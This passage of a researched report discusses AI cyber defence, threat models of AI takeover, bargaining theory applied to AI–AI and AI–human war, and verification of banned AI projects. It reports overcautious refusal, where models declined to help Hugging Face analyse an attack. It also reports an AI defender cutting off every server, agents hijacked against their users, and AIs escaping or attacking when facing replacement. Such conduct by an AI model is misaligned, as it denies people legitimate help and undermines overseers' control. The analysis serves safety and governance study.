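The conditions favored the defenders, who had administrator passwords and, in the military and company networks, a 30-minute head start on the attacker. On the network of 30 machines, they achieved their perfect score by setting firewalls that made every server unreachable. In a hospital, this would also cut off the staff who need those servers, but the researchers didn't penalize the defenders for it.

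A smaller model did worse than the larger one at defending the company network. It spotted the attacker ten times faster, but it locked itself out and failed to replace stolen passwords. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

Some of the researchers in both studies work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents, so independent tests would be useful. They should measure how many legitimate users lose service as well as how many attacks fail. Real incidents can't yet settle the question because CISA hasn't said how many attacks it has seen or how many organisations stopped one without help.

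### When the defender's own AI fails

Installing a defensive agent gives attackers a new target. AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (July 2026) reported that attackers could turn popular Anthropic and OpenAI agents against users who employed them for defence. The research group often criticises the AI industry, but it supported this claim with a demonstration. The damage a hijacked agent can do depends on its permissions. An agent that can only read alerts might leak them, while one that can disconnect any machine in a hospital from the network could shut the hospital down.

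Limiting a defensive agent's permissions helps, but the AI defenders that did best against attackers had control over every machine. Organisations that want that performance need to protect the agent at least as carefully as anything it defends, and keep a way to switch it off that doesn't depend on the agent itself.

A model may also refuse to help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face recorded about 17,600 actions over five days, according to Lachapelle, too many for people to analyse quickly. The large American models it tried refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Bomey and Sabin report that Anthropic's Mythos was one of the models it couldn't use. Hugging Face instead ran open-weight models on its own servers, including China's GLM-5.2.

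The criminals in the FBI's warning had less trouble with safeguards. On the ARTEX installations that investigators examined, cheap Chinese models were the most common, partly because they showed no safeguards when the operator described the work as security testing. In these cases, the strict safeguards on American models mostly inconvenienced the victim. Those safeguards still keep the strongest models from people who would misuse them, but a hospital under attack needs help within minutes and has no time to prove its identity. Developers could verify hospitals, utilities and security teams beforehand and give them access for emergencies.

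This case also complicates the argument for nonproliferation. A rule against publishing the weights of models that are good at hacking would have taken away Hugging Face's best alternative, unless commercial developers had first made their own models available to defenders.

Many organisations would struggle to use defensive AI even with full access. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says in a draft cited by Help Net Security that the hardest gaps to close are organisational. Response teams expect one incident at a time, and purchasing departments can't adopt a new defence within two to four weeks. Nouri wants the government to give small utilities, schools and local authorities tested tools and instructions.

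### Defence against an AI able to take over

Measurements so far cover only thefts and break-ins. Some AI safety researchers have asked whether defensive AI could also stop an AI system capable of taking over the world, assuming the defensive system is equally capable and does what its owners want.

A malicious AI might attack slowly or suddenly. In a slow attack, people rely on the AI in companies and infrastructure for years while it quietly gathers money and access for a coordinated strike. In a sudden attack, an AI that is excellent at hacking but poor at long-term strategy escapes soon after training and attacks at once. It may be unlikely to succeed, but might still try if its developers are about to replace it. Defenders have years to detect a slow attack through monitoring, though they have to distinguish the AI's preparations from ordinary business. A sudden attack is easier to recognise,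 but defences have to be in place before it begins.

A defensive AI is at a legal disadvantage. A hostile AI can copy itself onto stolen computers, spend stolen money and blackmail people. A defensive AI that obeys its owners has to obey the law, because they are responsible for what it does. But it can openly use money, staff and public communications, and ask the police for help. A government could relax the law for defensive AI, but citizens would then have to live with an AI that is allowed to enter their computers without their permission.

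Defenders usually respond to such uncertainty by layering safeguards, so that one catches what another misses. For instance, an AI trying to steal a weapons code might have to persuade five guards in turn. If it has an independent 30% chance with each, it succeeds about once in 400 attempts. Layering helps much less if an argument that persuades the first guard also persuades the others.

Layers of defence can protect against one kind of attack, but they don't help if the attacker can use another. An AI that can take over by releasing a virus doesn't need to defeat the best cyber defences. Suppose, for illustration, that the world has a 95% chance of withstanding a cyberattack, a 95% chance of resisting mass manipulation and a 70% chance of stopping an engineered pandemic, and that an attacker tries all three. The chance of surviving all of them is 63%. Improving cyber defence to 99% raises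 this only to 66%, while improving pandemic defence to 90% raises it to 81%.

Success in cyber defence is therefore weak evidence of safety in general. The tests of AI attackers and defenders did not measure how long physical defences take to make and deploy, or whether the harm can be reversed. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers in an afternoon and restore a damaged file from a copy. If a new biological virus were released, AI might help to identify it and design a vaccine within days, but factories would still have to make the doses, billions of people would have to take them, and any deaths would be irreversible. Defending against physical attacks requires sensors, barriers or interceptors near the target, which take years to buy and install.

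Even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, that wouldn't guarantee that defence wins, because some owners may want their AI to take over. If such a system stayed within the law until the last step, the police would have no grounds to stop it earlier.

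## Whether AI systems would fight or bargain

Owners of AI systems may come into conflict even if they don't want to take over the world. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI systems that faithfully serve people with opposed interests can end up in conflict. Developers mostly test these systems one at a time, although the systems will soon have to deal with each other.

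Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly. Parties with partly opposed aims are in conflict when another outcome would be better for at least one of them and worse for none. A war fits this definition, and so does a lawsuit that costs both sides more than the sum in dispute. An arms race that never leads to war also fits if both sides could have been just as safe with fewer weapons.

Some failures of cooperation should become less common as AI improves, because systems that share a goal but get in each other's way mostly need to communicate better. Conflict comes from opposed aims rather than a lack of skill, so it may get worse as systems become more capable. Hammond and colleagues cite modest experimental evidence. In GovSim, a 2024 test by Piatti and colleagues, groups of language models had to share resources such as a fishing lake or a pasture. Even the best of the 15 models used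 up the resource in nearly half the runs. Those models were much weaker than current ones, which may no longer make the same mistakes.

Hammond and colleagues name seven factors that make failures like this more likely. Agents may know things that others don't, and may be unable to make promises that others believe. Competition may favour aggressive systems. Systems that adapt to each other can create feedback loops, and a network can spread one system's error to many. A group of agents can develop abilities or goals that none of its members has, and connecting agents gives attackers new ways to compromise them.

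### Why AI systems might arm themselves

Turchin and Denkenberger go further in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, arguing that a self-improving AI would tend to arm itself whatever its purpose. They start from an older idea in AI safety, that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to keep running and gather resources. If its goal covers the whole planet, many others could obstruct it, including developers who might switch it off, governments that might attack it, and rival laboratories that might build a competitor. Even an AI with no rivals might prepare for one that could appear later. Turchin and Denkenberger use "arming" to mean acquiring any tool that can kill an opponent or change its will without negotiation, so erasing a rival laboratory's hard drives would count.

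Some researchers think rivals could appear quickly. If 1,000 teams each built a powerful general AI at a random time within one year, the second would typically arrive about eight hours after the first. They admit that most AI teams are not trying to build one. Researchers also disagree about whether the first AI's lead would grow or shrink as both improve. If it grows fast enough, there will be only one powerful AI and no war between equals.

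Two AI systems could come into conflict even if both aimed to help humanity. If they trusted each other, they could merge, or one could switch itself off. But if one suspected the other of lying about its goals, reading the other's source code might not remove the suspicion, because the code could be fake. Each would then arm itself in case the other was hostile.

This argument depends on the AI having goals without limits in space or time. Turchin and Denkenberger say that an AI with no need to dominate the world would probably have little effect on it. That seems wrong, since a system with a narrow military or financial job could do a lot of damage, but they give no reason to expect such a system to arm itself. They also show only why an AI would prepare to fight. Many states with armies and rivals are at peace, so war must have some further cause.

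### The puzzle of costly fighting

Wars are costly, so both sides would be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever the war would have settled. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argues that a good explanation of a war has to identify what stops the two sides from finding a deal they both prefer, as well as why fighting looks attractive to one of them.

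Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning it all, and each side loses 10 from fighting. On average, A gets 60 − 10 = 50 from a fight and B gets 40 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than fighting. Such splits exist because a deal avoids the combined loss of 20 from the fight.

The range of deals that both sides would accept can disappear if A and B disagree about who would win. If A puts its chance of winning at 80%, it demands at least 70. If B puts A's chance at 40%, B expects 50 from fighting and will concede at most 50. No deal satisfies both, so they fight.

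| A's estimate of its own chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Cost of fighting to each | Least that A accepts | Most that B concedes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 10 | 50 | 70 | Deal possible |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 70 | 50 | Fight |
| 80% | 40% | 25 | 55 | 65 | Deal possible |
| 62% | 58% | 1 | 61 | 59 | Fight |

In general, they fight if

*A's estimate − B's estimate > combined cost of fighting ÷ prize*

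If fighting would bring losses of 10 to each side, they can disagree by up to 20 percentage points and still make a deal. With losses of 1 each (last row), a disagreement of more than two points is enough for a fight. This is worrying in the case of AI systems because one with copies in several countries might lose only some rented servers in a fight. Neither system counts harm to outsiders as a loss unless something makes it care about that harm, so both could expect to lose little in a cyberwar that cut off a thousand hospitals.

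### Private information

Two sides that disagree about who would win could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Suppose A and B are disputing something worth 100, and war would do 10 worth of damage to each. B knows that A is either strong, with an 80% chance of winning, or weak, with a 40% chance, and thinks the two equally likely. A strong A would accept no less than 70 instead of fighting, and a weak A no less than 30. If B offers 70, it avoids war and keeps 30. If B offers 30, a weak A accepts and B keeps 70, but a strong A fights and B gets only 10 on average. The low offer therefore gives B an average of 40, compared with 30 from the high offer, so B makes the low offer despite knowing that it carries a 50% risk of war.

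A strong A can't prevent the war by announcing its strength, because a weak A would make the same announcement. B would offer 70 only if it thought A was more than two-thirds likely to be strong. A cleverer B would make the same offer, so better reasoning alone wouldn't prevent the war.

AI systems may find it harder than armies to prove their strength. A country can parade its tanks without weakening them. But if an AI's main weapon is an unknown flaw in its rival's software, showing the flaw lets the rival fix it. The abilities of AI systems are also hard to measure, and there are no past wars between them to help estimate each side's chances of winning.

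AI systems might be able to share secrets in ways that governments can't. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2023 result by DiGiovanni and Clifton showing that new deals become possible if each side can reveal what it knows on condition that this won't leave it worse off. Each side would also need to check that the other's information was genuine. Sharing computer code might make this easier, but a model's weights are still unreadable, so showing them to a rival would prove little.

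Private information is also a poor explanation for long wars. Powell notes in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. By then both sides usually know much about each other's strength. AI systems might learn each other's strength in hours, so if they fought for months, something other than private information would probably be preventing a deal.

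### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two sides can agree about their chances of winning and still fight because neither trusts the other to keep a deal. Suppose they are dividing something worth 100, and each loses 10 by fighting. A's chance of winning is 60%, but it rises to 75% if A attacks by surprise and falls to 45% if B does. A surprise attack is then worth 65 to A and 45 to B. These add up to 110, so any split of the 100 leaves at least one side tempted to attack. Both would prefer a 60–40 split to a war without surprise, but neither can be sure that the other won't strike first.

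Staying armed can cause a similar problem. If each side must spend 20 over time on defense, a 60–40 split leaves A with 40 and B with 20. A war that removed the threat for good would give them 50 and 30 on average. Powell treats this as a separate cause of war, in which deterring an enemy forever takes more resources than trying to eliminate it. Disarming together would leave both better off than either option, but each would have to trust the other to do it.

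Governments can't easily prove that they will keep a promise, as the discussion of American assurances to China showed. An AI might do better by changing its own goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an AGI might do this to make its promises and threats more convincing. They think such self-modification would conflict with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an AI's goals are independent of its intelligence, because a clever system would choose its goals partly by how others would react to them. Changing its goals would make the AGI more convincing only if others could see at least some of them.

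An AI that came to value keeping treaties as an end in itself would be a good partner. But the same ability to bind itself would help an extortionist, since threats are credible when a system has made itself carry them out at any cost. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine two AI systems that each build a weapon able to destroy the world and set it to go off unless the other gives in. If neither can reverse its commitment, catastrophe is certain.

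Being able to make binding commitments would remove one cause of war between AI systems and create another. Commitments would be safest if each system could see what the other had promised or threatened before binding itself. The research directions that Hammond and colleagues list include limiting AI systems' power to make commitments and keeping humans involved.

### Rapid shifts in power

Promises are hardest to trust when one side is about to become much stronger. Suppose the prize is now worth 10 a year for ten years. B has a 40% chance of winning if it fights today, so fighting today is worth 30 to it. In a year, A's chance of winning will rise from 60% to 95%.

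To keep the peace, A could give B the whole first year's payment of 10. But after the jump, A could expect 75.5 of the remaining 90 by fighting, so it would leave B at most 14.5. B would therefore get at most 24.5 in total by waiting, which is less than it could expect from attacking now. A could prevent the war by promising B a larger share later, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger.

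If A's chance rose only to 65%, B could still expect 21.5 from fighting later. Adding the first year's 10 gives B 31.5, more than it would get by attacking now. So if the increase is small enough, A can offer B enough to keep it from attacking. Negotiating every hour instead of every year wouldn't help much, because A could hand over only an hour's worth of the prize each time.

Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power also explain surprise attacks and wars over things that make their owner stronger, such as the Golan Heights, high ground that Israel captured from Syria in 1967. Chips could be a similar source of power for AI systems. A system that gives up half its chips to avoid a war will be weaker the next time its rival makes a demand.

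AI systems seem more exposed to this problem than states. A country's economy may take decades to overtake its rival's, but an AI might pull ahead after one training run, or by stealing a better model. Fast progress alone need not make war likely, because if two systems improve at the same rate, their chances against each other stay the same.

### Stakes that can't be split, and spite

Fearon thinks that prizes that seem impossible to divide, such as a throne that two princes both claim, rarely explain a war, because the two sides can usually take turns, draw lots or compensate the loser with something else. In the example, a lottery that gives A a 60% chance of the whole prize is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, so both prefer it to fighting.

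Powell argues that the difficulty is again trust. If B loses the draw, it gets nothing, but fighting would still be worth 30 to it, so it has a reason to reject the result. AI systems that could bind themselves to the result would have less trouble with this than princes do. An AI might still refuse any compromise if its developer gave it a goal that only complete control would satisfy, but that would be a strange goal to choose.

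Spite is a more serious problem. The calculations so far assume that each side cares only about its own share. If each side values a loss to the other half as much as an equal gain to itself, the range of possible deals shrinks from 50–70 to about 57–63. A disagreement of about seven percentage points over who would win is then enough to cause a fight, compared with 20 without spite. If each side values the other's loss as much as its own gain, the range disappears, because anything that makes one side better off makes the other equally worse off.

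AI systems didn't evolve to take revenge as people did, which is a reason to expect less spite from them. But they learn from human writing, which is full of spite, and developers may train them in contests where one side's loss is the other's win. Hammond and colleagues suggest changing the training data or methods to make AI systems less vengeful and less prone to see every dispute as win-or-lose. Developers can probably do more about spite than about the other causes of conflict, although an army might want an AI that values hurting the enemy.

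### When capable systems would fail to make peace

The strongest argument for peace is that AI systems able to fight a ruinous war should also be clever enough to avoid it. They could search through far more possible deals than human diplomats can and monitor whether everyone kept to them. They might allow their workings to be inspected, bind their successors to an agreement, or merge into one system that pursues both their goals. Near-copies of the same model might refrain from attacking each other even without a treaty, because each could reason that the other will probably make the same choice, so if it attacks, both probably will.

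In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) examine when this hope would fail. One possibility is that the systems don't find fighting costly, for example because they are extremely spiteful, so there is no outcome that all of them would prefer to fighting. The systems would then have no reason of their own to avoid a war, even if people could find it terrible.

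AI systems might also become able to start destructive conflicts before they can make commitments that others believe. Conflicts could break out in this early period, before the arrival of clever systems that could have kept the peace.

Current AI looks a little like this early period. AI agents can already break into well-run companies, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, but many results on how AI systems could make believable commitments were still theoretical when Hammond and colleagues reviewed them in 2025. Today's systems don't control enough to fight a ruinous war on their own behalf. But if their ability to attack keeps improving faster than their ability to make trustworthy deals, the dangerous period could be long.

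Systems could also have the means to make peace and fail to use them. An AI might have committed itself to a threat before it understood its rival, or its owner might forbid it to reveal anything to a foreign system. A government that didn't trust its own AI would be especially unlikely to let it show an enemy how it works or agree to a merger.

*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so war may not follow even when they are present. It compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a coin landed heads. If so, nobody should expect to predict which pair of AI systems will fight, but removing those conditions would still make fighting less likely.

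### War between AI and humanity

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies the bargaining model to conflict between AI systems and people. Goldstein considers AI systems whose goals conflict with ours and whose power is roughly equal to ours. Much stronger systems would have no need to bargain, and much weaker ones would pose little threat. AI systems wouldn't need their own government to go to war, since they could fight a civil war inside a human state.

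He thinks both information and trust would be worse in this war than in wars between humans. People might be so sure of winning that they never tried to negotiate, because many would see AI systems as tools rather than opponents. People would also have to expect the systems to keep getting stronger, perhaps in sudden jumps, and a side that is losing relative strength does best to attack early. A compromise would be difficult even to describe, because accepting an off-switch would weaken the AI systems and letting them improve themselves would weaken people.

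Goldstein also explains why such a war might be hard to limit. Even without a formal agreement, human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities or refrain from using poison gas because each expects the other to do the same. He models this as a game in which mutual restraint is worth 0.4 to each side and total war is worth 0.1. If one side fights without limits while the other holds back, the first gets 0.3 and the second gets nothing. With these payoffs, a side should show restraint only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so too.

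AI systems might have no cities or civilians that people could spare in return for AI systems sparing theirs, and their data centres may be inside human cities, so it isn't clear what limits each side would expect the other to respect. Goldstein's suggestions include limiting how fast AI improves, trading with AI systems, and even giving them a territory such as Antarctica. Supporters of a ban would presumably object that AI systems with land and money would be more dangerous if the peace broke down.

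Two AI systems fighting each other might agree on limits more easily than an AI system and humans would, because they would have more in common. But the limits that suit them may not protect people. For example, they might agree to spare each other's backup copies but still attack the power grid that both of them use and that hospitals depend on.

### Fighting by accident

A fight can also start without either side deciding it is worthwhile. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that nuclear missiles made it possible to fight a world war in about half an hour, and that two military AI systems might go from a stable standoff to open attack in minutes or milliseconds. They compare this to the 2010 stock-market crash, in which automated trading played a part.

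Hammond and colleagues describe a harmless case from 2011 in which two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting their prices in response to each other until both listed a biology textbook for $24 million. Neither program was designed to do anything unusual, and a person looking at either price would have seen at once that something was wrong.

Two defensive AI systems could escalate a conflict with each other. If each answers an intrusion with a response 10% stronger than the one it received, and they exchange one response every second, then after a minute the responses will be about 300 times as strong as at the start. If each response were 10% weaker instead, the exchange would die out. The difference between these settings may look trivial to the engineer who chooses them, and each system may behave well when tested without the other.

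Better bargaining would prevent this kind of war only if the systems stopped to bargain. Owners could limit how strongly their systems respond, or require a person's approval before a system acts outside its own network. Waiting for approval, however, brings back the delay that automatic containment is meant to avoid. Language models have also escalated in simulated military crises, which a later section covers.

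A third party could deliberately start a fight between two countries' AI systems. If a criminal gang attacked an American system from hacked computers in China, the American system might automatically retaliate against China, and the Chinese system might respond before either government knew the gang existed.

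## Whether a forbidden AI project could be detected in time

Governments can stop a dangerous AI project only if they find out about it before it succeeds. A ban needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others are complying. MAIM needs spies who can tell when a rival is close to superintelligence. In the earlier model of sabotage, a 95% chance of detection deterred a state from going ahead, but an 80% chance did not.

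To detect a forbidden AI project, a government would have to look for large clusters of chips, training runs, progress in research, and finished models that somebody is using to do research. The clusters are the easiest to find because they fill whole buildings and give off a lot of heat. Progress in research is harder to find because a new training method may exist only on a laptop and in a few people's heads.

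In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that governments could control the chips they know about, because inspectors can watch each site and cut its power if in doubt. They also think governments could follow new chips from the factory, since only a few companies can make them. They doubt that anyone could find all the chips that already exist, and the search gets harder as better methods reduce the number of chips a violator needs.

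### Satellites and electricity

A large data centre is difficult to hide because it has to get rid of its heat. One with computing power equal to 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs as much cooling equipment as a much bigger building normally would. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in a set of satellite pictures but missed all four smaller ones.

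| Size in H100 chips | Power | What shows from above | Time to reach the draft treaty's ban threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers too big for the building | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Nothing unusual; it fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months |

The last column uses the draft's assumption about chip speed. The threshold is low by current standards, but the times show that a government can't rely on noticing a run in progress. It has a better chance of noticing a data centre under construction, because most take 18 to 30 months to plan and build, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

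Satellite images are good for tracking construction. In April 2025, the builder of a data centre at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. Images suggest they were still nearing completion in August, though the company may have meant something else by "complete". Satellite images are less useful for finding an undisclosed site or showing what is happening inside a finished one. For xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, power estimates based on the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published figure was 300. With a range that wide, an owner could add thousands of chips without satellite images revealing it.

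Even a perfect estimate of a datacenter's size wouldn't show who was using it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI acknowledging that AI companies rent computing power from other firms, sometimes under secret arrangements.

Electricity records can help detect a data centre, because data centres use nearly the same amount of power day and night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too, and a 100-chip site looks like millions of ordinary business customers. A foreign government would also have to get the records from the power company or steal them.

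All this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers putting 100,000 chips on the seabed and finds this feasible only under demanding conditions. The best way to detect such a site would be to watch the few factories that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables.

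### Chip records

Sales records can show that chips are missing even when nobody knows where they are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million or so belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and they treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A violator who gathered 1% of those chips would have about 10,000.

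The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, estimates that if China started diverting chips a year before an agreement, it could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes this estimate. If all chips were equally powerful, that would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000 of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. The group stresses that the estimate is very uncertain and that its members had different intuitions about it.

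For future chip exports, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests comparing each buyer's declared use with its line of business, and auditing how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer. The first check would flag, for example, a furniture company with 2,000 AI chips. These checks only detect violations, which someone else must then act on.

### Inspections and monitoring devices

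An inspector inside a building can count the chips and see how they are connected. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows methods from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Inspectors would compare the building with its plans to rule out hidden rooms and leave cameras that show whether anyone has tampered with them.

Inspectors have to know where to go, and somebody has to be willing to send them. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever done so.

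Counting chips also doesn't show what they are computing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the data entering and leaving a cluster. Inspectors could later rerun parts of the declared work and check whether the results match the recording. Naci argues in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* that they wouldn't have to check everything, because a random sample only has to catch one instance of cheating. If a forbidden project needs 500 separate computations and inspectors recheck a random 1% of all the work, they have a 99% chance of picking at least one of the 500. Readers of Naci's proposal worried that if the system produced many false alarms, a cheat could dismiss a real alarm as another false one.

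Laboratories and armies won't want foreign inspectors to read their data. Lawfare describes a possible cryptographic solution, in which the owner runs an agreed check on the data and the inspector can confirm the result without seeing the data.

Much of the equipment for enforcing an AI treaty doesn't exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists meters built into chips, proofs of what a company trained and remote off-switches among the tools a treaty would need most, and finds that all of them are still in research and development. But *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that governments could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. That effort would include building a data centre that both sides had checked and could trust with their secrets. The equipment described in both papers could only monitor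 chips whose location is already known.

### Spies and whistleblowers

A hidden data centre still needs researchers, technicians, suppliers and maintenance staff, and any of them might talk. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 87% if 200 people know and 18% if 20 know. A government could lower these chances by choosing loyal people and watching their families.

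In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would probably be the best ways to find secret projects. He suggests offering whistleblowers money, as well as asylum for themselves and their families. An American programme for reporting financial crime pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties their reports lead to, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests undercover operations to catch people willing to join a secret project, and lie detectors, although scientists have not shown that lie detectors are reliable for screening. Secret AI research may be harder to find than secret weapons programmes were, because only its chips and data centres leave much physical trace.

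### Why use is harder to verify than training

When a company declares a training run, inspectors know which building to visit and can ask for the code and data. The company is trying to prove that the run happened and can show them the evidence.

Inspectors cannot rule out that someone has used an existing model dangerously. They would need to account for every copy of the model and every cluster able to run it, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Even on a cluster they were monitoring, they would have to read what people asked the model to do. Those requests might not reveal their purpose, since a request to make code run faster could come from a games company or a secret AI laboratory.

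Governments could also try to prevent training on the chips they monitor. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, so that developers lose a half-trained model before they can save it. The author guesses that governments would need about a year to put such measures in place, and that developers would need at least a year to get around them. Even with these measures, developers could still use the chips to run models that do AI research.

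Some models also become more capable when given more computing power to work through a problem. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that this can add new abilities without a new training run. He still thinks large training runs are worth monitoring, because they leave evidence before anyone can use the finished model, but he regards them as a temporary warning sign.

### The observability objection to MAIM

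Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers in August 2025 that MAIM fails if states can't see each other's progress. Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, since better algorithms can matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, cost much less to develop than leading American models and surprised senior officials in Washington. Progress might also come in a burst too fast for spies to follow, and the work would be spread over many laboratories and worksites.

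Finally, Arnold argues that spying can raise tensions, because a spy measuring a rival's progress can also steal its research. Each government would respond with more secrecy, and perhaps with false information about how far behind it was.

He describes two mistakes that could follow. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and sabotage it. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing until China had won. Fear of the second mistake makes the first more likely. A government also has a reason to attack first if it thinks its rival is about to attack based on poor information.

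Hendrycks and Khoja answer Arnold as they answer the RAND critics, arguing that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and that states would spy on each other and prepare sabotage even without MAIM. They also think governments won't hurry to set up verification without pressure, and that the threat of sabotage would provide it.

The reply is convincing about spying, which would continue even if everyone rejected MAIM, but less convincing about sabotage. A government that has promised to sabotage forbidden projects may attack because of a mistaken report that a government without that policy could set aside. Inspections would help, but some of the tools they need are years away. If governments adopt the threat of sabotage before inspections are ready, the time between the two will be the most dangerous period.

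### Research on a handful of chips

The draft treaty would restrict research as well as training, and Scher, who co-wrote it, has tried to work out how compliance could be checked. He cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The draft allows anyone to keep up to 16 H100s undeclared, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster this small.

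Researchers need more than eight chips to develop a new method fully, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Scher's most useful suggestion is to have inspectors review the code for all training on large, monitored clusters. A secret group then couldn't use its new method there without revealing it. It would have to scale the method up on hidden chips, and a cluster big enough for that is easier to find than eight chips.

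He lists 28 measures. Some, such as educating researchers about the rules, are cheap and would do little against a determined state. The table gives several of the more ambitious ones.

| Measure | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI review of code at declared laboratories | Forbidden experiments or training methods | Inspectors must be sure they have all the code and that nobody has fooled the reviewing AI |
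| Screening what people ask models to do | AI systems doing forbidden research | Users can disguise the work or move it to hidden chips |
| Testing new models | Unexplained jumps in ability | Models increasingly recognise tests, and nobody can predict normal progress well |
| Letting chips run only approved models | Attempts to run a model that could do AI research | It is hard to prove that an approved model can't do it |

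As long as leading AI research depends on a fairly small number of people, making it a crime would probably stop most of them. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative.

AI systems that can do the research themselves would remove much of this advantage. A secret project would then need chips but no human experts. It could copy its AI researchers freely, and they wouldn't quit, talk to a journalist or ask for asylum. AI companies are already working to automate their own research, so this might happen before an agreement comes into force. Monitoring AI systems closely would at least raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Scher also proposes keeping systems that can do AI research from being built or leaked, for instance by allowing no more than 5% of a model's training data to be computer code. Inspectors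 might be able to check that percentage, but nobody can yet establish the limits of what a finished model can do.

### False alarms

Suppose an agreement covers 100 sites and two of them are breaking the rules. A check catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On average it produces

*2 × 0.90 = 1.8 true alarms*

*98 × 0.05 = 4.9 false alarms*

so only about 27% of the alarms are true, even though the check is right about most sites.

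This is a good result for a government deciding where to send inspectors. It can visit about seven sites instead of 100 and will usually find both violators. But if it bombed every site that set off an alarm, it would hit nearly five innocent ones, any of which might be running a hospital's records, and would still miss a violator one time in ten.

A government might strike anyway. With these odds, striking makes sense if it thinks ignoring a real violator would be more than 2.7 times as bad as hitting an innocent site. A government that expects a rival's superintelligence to destroy it would put that ratio far higher.

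A second, independent check of the flagged sites, with the same error rates, would leave 1.6 true alarms and 0.2 false ones, so about 87% of the remaining alarms would be true. But the checks may not be independent. A data centre that does secret military work might look suspicious in satellite images, and its operators might then refuse entry to inspectors, even if it breaks no rule about AI.

False alarms also multiply as governments look for smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 megawatts. If two of 10,000 sites were violators, the same check would produce about 500 false alarms and, on average, only 1.8 true ones. At that scale, an alarm would barely justify an inspection and would not justify a missile strike.

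### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in early 1963 while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites on Soviet territory. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. They also disagreed about other things, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

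Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a scientist. A country could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, and opponents of the ban argued that this possibility alone made a full ban unacceptable. Supporters replied that muffling a test would be difficult and that being caught would have serious consequences. Opponents of an AI agreement could make the same argument about underwater data centres.

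The Soviet Union had reason to fear that inspectors would spy. Daley expects this problem to be worse with AI, because the records that show whether a company is obeying a limit can also show how fast it works and which sites serve the army. If a government restricts access to protect these secrets, its rival has more doubts and asks for more access. Better AI tools for analysing the records would help inspectors catch more violations, but also extract more secrets.

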